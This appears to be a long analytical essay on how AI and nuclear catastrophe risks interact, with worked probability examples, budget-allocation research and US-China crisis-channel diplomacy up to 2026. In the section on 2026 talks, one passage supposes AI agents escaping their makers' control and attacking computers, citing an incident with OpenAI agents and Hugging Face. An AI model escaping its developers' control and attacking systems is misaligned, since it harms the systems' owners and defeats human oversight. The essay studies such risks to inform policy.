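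Suppose that *a* is 0.08, *n* is 0.037, and either catastrophe alone would cause a loss of 10 units and both together a loss of 100. The bracket is then 80. If the catastrophes are independent, *j* is 0.00296 and the expected loss is 1.41. If they are positively correlated and *j* is 0.00485, the expected loss rises to 1.56. Both catastrophes then occur in fewer than one future in 200, but those futures account for almost a third of the expected loss. Ord's objection that independent disasters rarely coincide is stronger when both risks are smaller. If the risks were independent and each were 1 in 100, the bracket would add only 4 per cent to the expected loss.

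The two losses may also differ greatly in size. Ord thinks a nuclear war would rarely be existential, whereas his AI estimate concerns existential catastrophe. If the loss is 100 from an AI catastrophe, 10 from a nuclear one and 100 from both, the bracket is only −10. With *j* at 0.00485, this lowers the expected loss by less than 1 per cent. Someone with views like these can almost ignore the correlation, unless a nuclear war would make an otherwise survivable AI disaster unsurvivable.

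### Losses of wealth and losses of welfare

A pair of catastrophes can belong to different cases depending on how one measures the loss. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which two catastrophes will certainly happen unless society pays to avert them. Each would halve the world's consumption. Together they would reduce it by 75 per cent, which is less than the sum of the two separate losses. But losing a given amount hurts people more when they are poorer. The example measures welfare at any time as −1 divided by consumption, so one catastrophe lowers it from −1 to −2 and both lower it to −4. The welfare loss is 1 for one catastrophe and 3 for two, so the case is compounding when the loss is measured in welfare.

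Each danger therefore makes removing the other more valuable. To avert one catastrophe, society would permanently give up at most 33 per cent of its consumption if it faced only that danger, and at most 40 per cent if it also faced the other. If the loss occurs only once, however, a second danger makes removing the first less valuable.

Society would give up 60 per cent of consumption to avert both catastrophes, not 80, because after the first sacrifice it has less left to spend. If averting each one cost 35 per cent of consumption, society should avert only one, even though each would be worth averting by itself. Martin and Pindyck find that the usual rule of doing whatever is worth more than it costs holds when projects are small compared with the economy and not too numerous. Inspections, hotlines and safety research are small enough that their effect on the budget hardly matters, but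 the way the losses from the two catastrophes combine still does.

### Total risk when the loss is once-only

If both catastrophes meant human extinction, *j* would have to be zero. But a once-only loss can also be a permanent collapse or tyranny that leaves people alive. A second catastrophe could then still happen, although humanity's future would already be lost. With *a* at 0.08 and *n* at 0.037, total risk depends on *j* as follows:

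| Relation between the catastrophes | *j* | Total risk, *a* + *n* − *j* | Saved by removing nuclear risk alone, *n* − *j* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They exclude each other** | 0 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| **They are independent** | 0.00296 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| **They are positively correlated** | 0.00485 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| **Nuclear catastrophe comes only with AI catastrophe** | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0 |

The saving in the last column is the total risk in the column before it minus 0.08, the risk that would remain if nobody could start a nuclear war and AI risk stayed the same. Preventing a nuclear catastrophe saves the future only if no AI catastrophe would have ruined it anyway. In the bottom row, every future with a nuclear catastrophe also has an AI catastrophe, so preventing the nuclear one does not reduce total risk.

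Positive correlation lowers total risk only if *a* and *n* stay the same. A shared cause that makes both catastrophes more likely raises *a* and *n* as well as *j*, just as sleepless nights make each of the student's failures more likely as well as making them coincide. Removing that cause would reduce the correlation and still lower total risk.

Overlap also makes it harder to divide the total between the two risks. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay about Ord's 2020 book, quotes his view that the importance of an existential risk is usually the amount it contributes to total risk. When *j* is 0.00485, removing nuclear risk alone lowers total risk by 0.032, and removing AI risk alone lowers it by 0.075. These reductions add up to 0.107, but total risk is 0.112. The difference of 0.005 is the probability of both catastrophes, since removing only one risk would still leave the other catastrophe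 in those cases.

### Why the cause of the correlation matters

The savings in the table assume that removing nuclear risk leaves AI risk at 0.08, which is correct if a shared cause produced the correlation. For example, if a shared cause has a 30 per cent chance of being present and raises AI risk from 5 to 15 per cent and nuclear risk from 1 to 10 per cent, *j* is 0.00485. Making nuclear war impossible would not change how often this cause led to an AI catastrophe, so the saving is 0.037 − 0.00485, or about 0.0322.

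Nuclear catastrophe might instead raise AI risk directly, perhaps because the survivors are desperate enough to use unsafe systems. With the same *a*, *n* and *j*, an AI catastrophe accompanies 0.00485/0.037, or 13.1 per cent, of nuclear catastrophes. Its probability in futures without a nuclear catastrophe is (0.08 − 0.00485)/0.963, or 7.8 per cent. Preventing nuclear catastrophe would lower overall AI risk to 7.8 per cent, and total risk would fall from 0.1122 to 0.0780. This reduction of 0.0341 is about 6 per cent larger than if a shared cause were responsible for the correlation.

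A stronger correlation makes the difference much larger:

| Why the catastrophes coincide | Saved by removing nuclear risk if *j* = 0.00485 | Saved if *j* = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|
| **A shared cause raises both risks** | 0.0322 | 0 |
| **AI catastrophe raises nuclear risk** | 0.0322 | 0 |
| **Nuclear catastrophe raises AI risk** | 0.0341 | 0.0353 |

In the right-hand column, every nuclear catastrophe comes with an AI catastrophe. If that is because only an AI catastrophe could set off a nuclear war, preventing the war leaves the AI catastrophe in place. If it is because nuclear war always leads to an AI catastrophe, preventing the war prevents both. So *a*, *n* and *j* alone are not enough to tell whether nuclear safety is worthless or extremely valuable.

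The direction of cause also matters when one catastrophe prevents the other. If nuclear catastrophe makes a later AI catastrophe impossible, *j* is zero and the table of total risk overstates the benefit of removing nuclear risk. The table gives a reduction of 0.037, but some of the futures that avoid nuclear catastrophe would then have an AI catastrophe. AI risk would rise from 0.08 to 0.08/0.963, or 0.0831, so total risk would fall by only 0.0339.

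To value an action, forecasters would therefore have to estimate both *j* and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if somebody prevented nuclear war and changed nothing else.

### Dividing a budget among independent risks

People struggle to allocate money between losses that can happen only once, even when those losses are uncorrelated. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants had to divide $100 million among projects against three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. They were told each disaster's probability and how far it would fall if they spent the whole budget on that disaster. Half the money would achieve half the reduction. In the first experiment, 783 people who passed an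 attention check each solved six such problems, drawn from a set of 120.

Because the disasters are independent, the chance of surviving all three is the product of the chances of surviving each. A dollar that raises one chance from 4 to 5 per cent multiplies the product by 1.25, while a dollar that raises another from 40 to 41 per cent multiplies it by only 1.025. The next dollar should go to the disaster with the lowest ratio of survival probability to the improvement a dollar buys. Each dollar raises the ratio for the disaster it addresses, so a large enough budget will make two or more ratios equal, and the rest of the money should keep them equal.

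This rule can favour the option that looks worse. Elga and colleagues give the example of two disasters that people would survive with probabilities of 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the first probability to 9 per cent makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent. Raising the second to 80 per cent makes it only 3.2 per cent, although that increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

Participants sensibly gave more money to disasters that responded well to spending, but too little to the disasters people were least likely to survive. They also divided the money too evenly. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure that runs from 0 (everything spent on one disaster) to 1.10 (an equal split), while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

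A second experiment gave 1,289 other people the same problems, stated as the chance of avoiding each disaster. Some of them also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which should have made the calculation easier. Neither version produced better allocations, and 59 per cent of those shown the factor failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

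The experiments do not show how governments would choose, because the participants were members of the public and the money was imaginary. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that real spending usually has diminishing returns. When it does, splitting the money more evenly can be right, because the first few million dollars spent on a neglected danger may achieve more than the last few million spent on a familiar one.

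Assuming independence also leaves out shared causes, which matter for AI and nuclear war in two ways. Participants could not act on a shared cause because no project reduced more than one risk. The chance of surviving every disaster also equals the product of the chances of surviving each one only if the disasters are independent. If a shared cause meant that nuclear catastrophe came only with AI catastrophe, following the rule would still mean spending some money on nuclear risk when it was cheap to reduce, but that spending would not raise the chance of surviving both. Elga and colleagues suggest testing whether a clearer account of what causes the risks would change how people divide the money.

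### How large the risks have to be

Elga and colleagues generated their problems at random, so many of their disasters had far higher probabilities than most estimates of existential risk. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that when every risk is 10 per cent or less, one can simply add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed. If people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance is worth 10 per cent more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more.

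Elga noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where he says the surprising effects of combining risks make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. *A critique of The Precipice* disputes several of the book's methods for setting priorities but calls its mathematics of combined risks very solid. It is more doubtful about Ord's principle that, when nobody knows which risk is easier to reduce, resources should be divided in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. It traces the principle to an article where it was only a conjecture. Even if the principle is right, accounting for the overlap hardly changes the division. With *j* at 0.00485, nuclear risk would receive 30 per cent of the money instead of 32 per cent.

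In the running example, both risks are small enough that the rule about survival probabilities makes little difference. Suppose the risks are independent and a budget could lower either one by three percentage points, with constant returns. The best plan is to spend everything on reducing AI risk, which would lower total risk by 2.89 points. Spending everything on reducing nuclear risk would lower it by 2.76 points. The difference is only 0.13 of a point, so if nuclear work were slightly cheaper, it would be the better choice.

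The effects are much larger at higher levels of risk. For two independent risks of equal size, the figures are these:

| Each risk | Sum of the two | Actual total risk | Saved by removing one | Saved by then removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 2% | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 1 point |
| **10%** | 20% | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| **30%** | 60% | 51% | 21 points | 30 points |
| **50%** | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
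| **90%** | 180% | 99% | 9 points | 90 points |

If each risk is 10 per cent, adding them overstates the total by about 5 per cent. If each is 30 per cent, adding them overstates the total by 18 per cent, and removing one lowers the total by 21 percentage points rather than 30. If each is 90 per cent, removing one achieves little unless somebody also removes the other.

When a shared cause produces the correlation, overlap reduces the value of removing nuclear risk by the fraction *j*/*n*, the share of nuclear catastrophes that an AI catastrophe would accompany. In the running example, the reduction is 8 per cent if the two risks are independent and 13 per cent if *j* is 0.00485. Both corrections are small given that Ord's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Overlap would cut the value of removing nuclear risk to a third only if an AI catastrophe accompanied two-thirds of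 nuclear ones.

Both risks therefore have to be well above 10 per cent before overlap changes the total much, unless the correlation is very strong. But overlap can greatly reduce the value of removing one risk even if only the other is large. On Ord's figures, if the two are independent, removing the 0.1 per cent nuclear risk would lower total risk by 0.09 of a percentage point, only a tenth less than its full size. If AI risk were 90 per cent instead, removing the same nuclear risk would lower the total by only 0.01 of a point. With the AI risk also removed, it would lower the total by 0.1 of a point, ten times as much.

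## The value of acting on a shared cause compared with acting on each risk

In the running example, the probabilities of 0.08 for an AI catastrophe, 0.037 for a nuclear one and 0.00485 for both came from a shared cause with a 30 per cent chance of being present. If that cause is intense rivalry between the great powers, ending it would lower both risks. We can compare that reduction with the reduction from acting on each risk separately. All the figures are illustrative.

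Banks use similar models for operational risks, such as fraud and computer failures. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a common factor that changes from year to year and affects several risks. Using one factor leaves less to estimate, because ten risks form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, but have only ten links to the factor. However, many of these factors can't be observed directly, so practitioners define them loosely, for example as changes in the political environment. "Intense rivalry" is no more precise as a description of a shared cause of nuclear and AI catastrophe.

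### The common-cause model

Given the state of rivalry, the two catastrophes are independent:

| | Intense rivalry (30%) | No intense rivalry (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| **Nuclear catastrophe** | 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| **Both** | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.485% |
| **At least one** | 23.5% | 5.95% | 11.2% |

The covariance is the amount by which *j* exceeds the product of the two average risks. Under rivalry, AI risk is 0.07 above its average and nuclear risk is 0.063 above its own. Without rivalry they are 0.03 and 0.027 below. Multiplying each pair of deviations and weighting the results by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.00132 + 0.00057 = 0.00189. If *q* is the probability of rivalry, the general formula is

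covariance = *q*(1 − *q*) × (rise in AI risk) × (rise in nuclear risk) = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.00189.

Adding this to 0.08 × 0.037 = 0.00296 gives *j* = 0.00485. The correlation coefficient is only 0.037, although rivalry accounts for 37.5 per cent of the AI risk and 73 per cent of the nuclear risk. Risks of these sizes allow a coefficient as high as 0.66, so that limit does not explain the low value. Even under intense rivalry, 85 per cent of futures avoid an AI catastrophe and 90 per cent avoid a nuclear one, so chance largely hides the effect of rivalry.

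The correlation is also a poor guide to the value of removing the cause. If only the probability of rivalry changes, the two move quite differently:

| Probability of intense rivalry | Correlation coefficient | Fall in total risk if rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| **30%** | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| **50%** | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| **90%** | 0.008 | 0.158 |
| **100%** | 0 | 0.176 |

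If rivalry were certain, the two catastrophes would be independent, because a cause that never varies cannot make two events vary together. But ending rivalry would then reduce the total risk more than it would if rivalry were less likely. Someone who used correlations to find shared causes would therefore miss the most persistent ones.

### What ending rivalry saves

If the loss can occur only once, ending rivalry would lower total risk by 47 per cent, from 0.1122 to 0.0595.

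AI risk would fall by 0.03 and nuclear risk by 0.027. Adding these gives 0.057, which is too high by 0.0044 because futures in which rivalry would have led to both catastrophes are counted twice.

Valuing the two effects separately and adding them leads to the opposite mistake. If ending rivalry lowered only AI risk, it would save 0.027, and if it lowered only nuclear risk, it would save 0.023. The sum is 0.050, about 5 per cent less than the true figure. Each effect is worth more when the other also occurs, because avoiding an AI catastrophe achieves more if a nuclear war doesn't ruin the same future.

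The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of dependence to argue that people overrate work on existential risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) says that people overvalue an action when they ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers the action leaves in place. *High risk, low reward* concludes, paradoxically, that the more pessimistic people are about humanity's chances, the less they should value reducing any one risk. An action on a shared cause is less exposed to this objection than an action on a single risk, because it also removes some of the background risk. It does nothing about dangers that don't depend on that cause, such as a natural pandemic.

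Thorstad also lists confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all periods as a mistake. If the risks in the running example recurred every century, humanity could expect to survive about 7.9 more centuries. Ending rivalry would add about 0.5 centuries if it lasted for one century and 7.9 if it were permanent. Removing AI risk would add 0.7 centuries if it lasted for one century and 18 if it were permanent. Whether the improvement lasts therefore matters far more than which action produces it.

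### An exchange rate between actions

Few actions would end rivalry completely. An action that made rivalry 1 per cent less likely would lower its probability from 0.30 to 0.297. Total risk changes in proportion to that probability, so the action would lower total risk by 1 per cent of 0.0527, or 0.000527.

Removing all AI risk would save 0.0752 and removing all nuclear risk would save 0.0322. If a separate action lowers a risk by the same percentage with and without rivalry, then removing 1 per cent of the shared cause is worth as much as removing

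- 0.70 per cent of AI risk (0.0527/0.0752), or
- 1.64 per cent of nuclear risk (0.0527/0.0322).

Ending rivalry would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe more than making nuclear war impossible would, but less than eliminating AI risk would, because most AI risk in the example has causes other than rivalry.

The rate compares percentages of each risk, not percentage points. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, gives a reason for this. It describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and recovering if it does. The probability of extinction from a given danger is the product of the probabilities that each layer fails. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk, so the paper recommends asking which one can be halved the most times.

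Because the risk is the product of each layer's probability of failure, a shared cause could have a large effect without being decisive at any single layer. Rivalry might make a war more likely to start, harder to stop and harder to recover from. If it made each layer a little over twice as likely to fail, the risk would be ten times as high, as nuclear risk is in the running example. An action that made each layer a quarter less likely to fail would lower the risk by 58 per cent. An analyst who considered only how wars start would underestimate that reduction.

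Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call bad global governance an underlying risk factor of this kind. They nevertheless leave open whether the next dollar should go to a specific risk, a group of risks or an underlying factor, and they do not model how risks interact. The exchange rate answers their question for one set of figures, and it changes with the kind of loss:

| Loss from AI alone, nuclear alone, both | 1% of the shared cause in terms of AI risk | 1% of the shared cause in terms of nuclear risk |
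|---|---|---|
| **10, 10, 10 (once-only)** | 0.70% | 1.64% |
| **10, 10, 20 (losses add)** | 0.71% | 1.54% |
| **10, 10, 100 (losses compound)** | 0.77% | 1.21% |
| **100, 10, 100 (AI far worse)** | 0.41% | 10% |

The comparison changes little whether the losses from the two catastrophes overlap or add. If the losses compound, separate nuclear work becomes relatively more valuable, because preventing either catastrophe prevents the much worse case in which both happen. The comparison depends most on whether one catastrophe is much worse than the other. For someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the value of ending rivalry comes almost entirely from its effect on AI risk, and the rate falls close to 0.375, the share of AI risk attributable to rivalry.

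Beliefs about probability can have the same effect. In the earlier example of tense and calm centuries, which used Ord's figures as averages, tension accounted for only a fifth of the AI risk. Removing 1 per cent of the tension would then be worth as much as removing 0.21 per cent of the AI risk or 23 per cent of the nuclear risk. Someone who accepted those figures should prefer AI safety work to easing tension unless removing 1 per cent of the tension was nearly five times as easy as removing 1 per cent of the AI risk.

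### Overlap with separate actions

Ending rivalry and making AI safer are partial substitutes, so doing one leaves less for the other to achieve. Halving AI risk saves 0.0376 if rivalry continues, but only 0.0248 if rivalry has ended. The stand-alone values of the two actions add up to 0.0902, but doing both would save 0.0774, so the sum overstates the benefit by about 17 per cent.

Nuclear safety work loses even more of its value, because rivalry causes most of the nuclear risk in the example. Halving nuclear risk saves 0.0161 on its own but only 0.0048 after rivalry ends, a drop of 70 per cent.

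The size of the overlap depends on how the separate action works. For example, inspections designed for a race may be useless without one, while governments may keep to safety rules in calm times and suspend them in a race. The four AI actions below differ in this respect:

| Effect of the AI action | Saving with rivalry as it stands | Saving once rivalry has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Halves AI risk in every future** | 0.0376 | 0.0248 |
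| **Halves AI risk only under rivalry** | 0.0203 | 0 |
| **Halves AI risk only without rivalry** | 0.0173 | 0.0248 |
| **Lowers AI risk by 2.5 percentage points in every future** | 0.0241 | 0.0248 |

Only the measures in the first two rows are substitutes for ending rivalry. The safety rules in the third row would be worth 43 per cent more without rivalry. The last row might describe research that fixes a technical fault that is equally dangerous whether or not states are racing. Ending rivalry would raise its value slightly, because a nuclear war would be less likely to waste the benefit.

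Overlap can also change which combination of actions is best. For example, a budget might cover any two of three equally expensive actions: weakening rivalry by 40 per cent, halving AI risk and halving nuclear risk. Individually, these would lower the overall risk by 0.0211, 0.0376 and 0.0161 respectively.

| Pair of actions | Sum of stand-alone savings | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaken rivalry and halve AI risk** | 0.0586 | 0.0535 |
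| **Halve AI risk and halve nuclear risk** | 0.0537 | 0.0549 |
| **Weaken rivalry and halve nuclear risk** | 0.0371 | 0.0326 |

Halving AI risk and weakening rivalry are the two best actions when each is judged on its own. But the best pair is acting on AI risk and nuclear risk separately, because each of those actions makes the other slightly more valuable.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe choosing actions under a fixed budget as a knapsack problem, the mathematical problem of deciding which items to pack when they won't all fit. They add that the links between risks make it better to evaluate whole suites of actions than isolated ones. Elga and colleagues gave similar advice based on experiments in which the risks were independent. A shared cause strengthens the case for evaluating actions together, because the value of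 an action then depends on what else is in the plan.

### Causes with opposite effects

A condition can also raise one risk and lower the other. The faster and more open AI race that Kreps suggested is a possible example. Openness could reduce the fear that a rival is about to monopolize AGI, and so reduce the temptation to attack, but speed could make loss of control more likely.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a race, which raises AI risk from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers nuclear risk from 0.06 to 0.01. The covariance is now negative, at −0.00105. Preventing the race would reduce average AI risk by 0.03 but increase average nuclear risk by 0.015. Total risk would fall by 0.0155, from 0.1225 to 0.1070, which is about half the benefit that someone looking only at AI would expect.

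If nuclear risk without the race were above 11.4 per cent instead of 6 per cent, preventing the race would raise total risk. It would also raise total risk, by 0.009, if all the AI probabilities were a fifth as large.

By contrast, dividing the AI probabilities by five in the original example would lower the value of ending rivalry from 0.0527 to 0.0321 but leave it positive. Baum and Barrett call these cases risk-risk tradeoffs and risk-risk synergies. In a synergy, where one action lowers several risks, people can agree that the action helps without agreeing on which risk is larger. In a tradeoff, they may disagree about whether it helps at all. This is an advantage of shared-cause actions because experts' estimates of both risks differ widely.

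Acting on a shared cause has an advantage over acting on each risk only if it reduces both risks. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that for many proposed measures, including reductions in nuclear arsenals, nobody knows whether the net effect on nuclear risk alone would be good or bad. Having to account for AI risk as well can only make the net effect harder to judge.

When the effects conflict, acting on a single risk can complement acting on the shared cause. In the open-race example, halving nuclear risk saves 0.0212 by itself but 0.0285 after someone prevents the race, because nuclear risk is then higher. Together, the two actions save 0.044, about 20 per cent more than the sum of what each saves alone. A government that wanted to slow an open race would therefore have more reason to invest in nuclear safety.

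### One policy against two independent catastrophes

These calculations assume that either catastrophe would end humanity's prospects. Martin and Pindyck study disasters that people survive and that can strike repeatedly. Background risk then makes averting a disaster more valuable because it leaves the survivors poorer, as in their example of halved consumption. In Thorstad's case, background risk might leave nobody to benefit. Which argument applies to nuclear war depends on whether its survivors could rebuild.

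Their main rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert a catastrophe, and let τ be the share it would actually have to give up. If welfare is −1 divided by consumption, as before, the benefit and the cost in terms of welfare are

B = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score, which is (1 + the sum of the benefits) divided by the product of (1 + K) across the projects, where K reflects each project's cost. The costs multiply because each project is paid for out of what remains after paying for the others.

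Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to three catastrophes. Averting the first would cost a third of consumption, and society would be willing to pay up to half, so K is 0.5 and B is 1. Averting each of the other two would cost a fifth, and society would be willing to pay up to three-eighths, so K is 0.25 and B is 0.6.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 |
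| **First only** | 2/1.5 | 1.33 |
| **All three** | 3.2/(1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| **Second and third** | 2.2/(1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first, but the best plan when it can avert several leaves the first out. Starting with the best single project and adding others can therefore lead to the wrong combination, as with the three actions under a fixed budget.

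The rule favours a policy that averts two catastrophes for one payment. If a single policy averted the second and third catastrophes for a fifth of consumption, its score would be 2.2/1.25, or 1.76. It would be better than two separate policies if it cost less than the 36 per cent of consumption they would cost together.

Martin and Pindyck consider a single policy that would avert both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. They treat the two as one type of catastrophe that occurs as often as both combined and causes the damage of either a nuclear or a biological attack. Their method also covers a policy that partly averts each, by different amounts. The events remain independent, so an attack of one kind does not make the other more likely. A shared action can therefore be valuable even when the correlation is zero. The common-cause model adds a correlation, but most of the value still comes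 from the action's effect on each risk.

Their rough estimates for seven catastrophes show that a shared policy could make it worthwhile to avert a catastrophe that would not justify a policy of its own. They put the cost of averting nuclear terrorism and of averting bioterrorism at 3 per cent of consumption each. If people are strongly averse to risk, the best plan averts nuclear terrorism but not bioterrorism, although society would pay up to 8 per cent to avert bioterrorism if that were the only project. By their rule, a single policy that averted both would be worth choosing at a cost of up to about 4.8 per cent.

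Martin and Pindyck describe these inputs as speculative. The conclusion also depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, which implies milder risk aversion, each project can be judged separately, and society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

### When each kind of action wins

In the running example, the same money might weaken rivalry by one percentage, AI risk by another or nuclear risk by a third. Weakening rivalry is the better use of it if the percentage is more than 1.43 times the percentage for AI risk, and more than 0.61 times the percentage for nuclear risk. These thresholds are the exchange rates turned upside down. They shift considerably with the assumptions about rivalry:

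| Assumption changed | Saved by ending rivalry | 1% of rivalry in terms of AI risk | 1% of rivalry in terms of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.0527 | 0.70% | 1.64% |
| **Rivalry is half as likely (15%)** | 0.0263 | 0.42% | 1.26% |
| **Rivalry has no effect on AI risk, which is always 5%** | 0.0257 | 0.53% | 0.73% |
| **Rivalry has no effect on nuclear risk, which is always 1%** | 0.0297 | 0.38% | 3.2% |
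| **Half of each rise in risk has another cause** | 0.0257 | 0.34% | 0.80% |

The third row matters most for the claim that rivalry is a shared root cause. If rivalry affects only nuclear risk, weakening it by 1 per cent is worth less than removing 1 per cent of nuclear risk directly. Ending rivalry is worth more than abolishing nuclear risk only because rivalry also affects AI risk, and the evidence is weakest for that effect.

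The last row is for the case where something that tends to accompany rivalry, such as reckless leaders, causes half of the added risk. The table of risks with and without rivalry would not change, and neither would the correlation. But ending rivalry would lower the risks only half as much, so its value would drop by about half.

Acting on a shared cause is most attractive when the cause is likely to be present, both risks depend heavily on it and neither loss is much larger than the other. It also suits people who disagree about which risk is larger, as long as they agree that the cause worsens both. Acting on the risks separately is better when one risk is much larger and has mostly other causes, as AI risk does on Ord's figures, or when the cause raises one risk and lowers the other. Targeting a shared cause is no use if nobody can change it, even if it accounts for a large share of the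 risk.

The action must also change what would otherwise happen. *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two x risks*, an essay on AI and engineered pandemics, acknowledges that cooperation would deserve less priority if governments were going to cooperate anyway, or if they could not monitor dangerous work closely enough without seriously compromising civil liberties. In the running example, if half of the reduction in rivalry would have happened anyway, only the other half counts, so the action can cost only half as much and still compete with a separate action.

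When the loss can happen only once, it matters less than one might expect whether nuclear and AI catastrophes are independent given the state of rivalry. If an AI catastrophe became twice as likely after a nuclear one, because survivors took more risks, the correlation would be stronger. Ending rivalry would still save 0.0527, because the extra AI catastrophes would happen only in futures that nuclear war had already ruined. If people could recover from the war, those extra catastrophes would add to the loss, so preventing the war, whether by ending rivalry or by a separate nuclear action, would be worth more.

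## Cost, delay and side effects of acting on the shared causes

In the running example, acting on the shared cause has an advantage only if it makes intense rivalry less likely. A government cannot order a rivalry to end, and the steps it can take, such as installing a communications link, exchanging promises or holding talks, may leave the rivalry as strong as before.

An action that makes rivalry less dangerous but no less likely can still be valuable. If it cut nuclear risk under intense rivalry from 10 to 9 per cent, total risk would fall by about 0.26 percentage points, as much as if rivalry had become 5 per cent less likely. But the whole benefit would come from lower nuclear risk, as it would with a separate action on nuclear risk.

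### Crisis channels

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced the final bargain on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, which began working that August. It carried typed messages rather than voices, which left less room for mistranslation and gave the reader time to think.

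The best evidence that the hotline between Washington and Moscow helped comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American planes took off from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Nobody can know whether the crisis would have ended differently without the hotline.

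The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, and meet every year to discuss complaints. According to the US Navy, serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

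Relations were improving in 1972, which may explain part of the decline in incidents. But the yearly meetings continued through the early 1980s, when relations were much worse, so the agreement did not depend entirely on goodwill. Each captain could also see whether the other was obeying the rules. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had no inspections. Soviet leaders kept developing biological weapons for decades, as 80,000 Hours points out, and accidental releases from research facilities killed dozens of people.

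The hotline and the naval agreement made crises less dangerous, but they didn't end the rivalry, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986. They therefore acted only on nuclear risk. A communication channel is also useless if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

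### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China declined to join them, GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports, but it publicly made that commitment two months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", according to a White House statement quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and China's official summary made the same point.

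There is less evidence that the agreement changed what either country did. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not come from a fear that either country was about to give AI that control. If neither was planning to, the promise prevents little at first. It could matter later if fear of a surprise attack gave one of them a reason to hand over control, but breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

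The promise is harder to check than the rules for ships, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer or a program would make the launch decision. It addresses one direct link between AI and nuclear war, but it does not slow an AI race or help keep an AI system under control.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on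 crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The incident channel is unusual because it could reduce both risks. Suppose American AI agents escaped their makers' control and attacked Chinese computers, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A quick warning could help Chinese engineers contain the agents and stop Chinese leaders from mistaking the attack for an act of the US government. But American officials would have to admit the failure to a rival, and Chinese leaders would have to believe them, even though a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

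EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not cover who would staff the AI alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 U.S.-Soviet hotline was operating about ten weeks after the two countries agreed to it, but it only had to carry messages between two leaders. An AI channel also needs rules about what counts as an incident.

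Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

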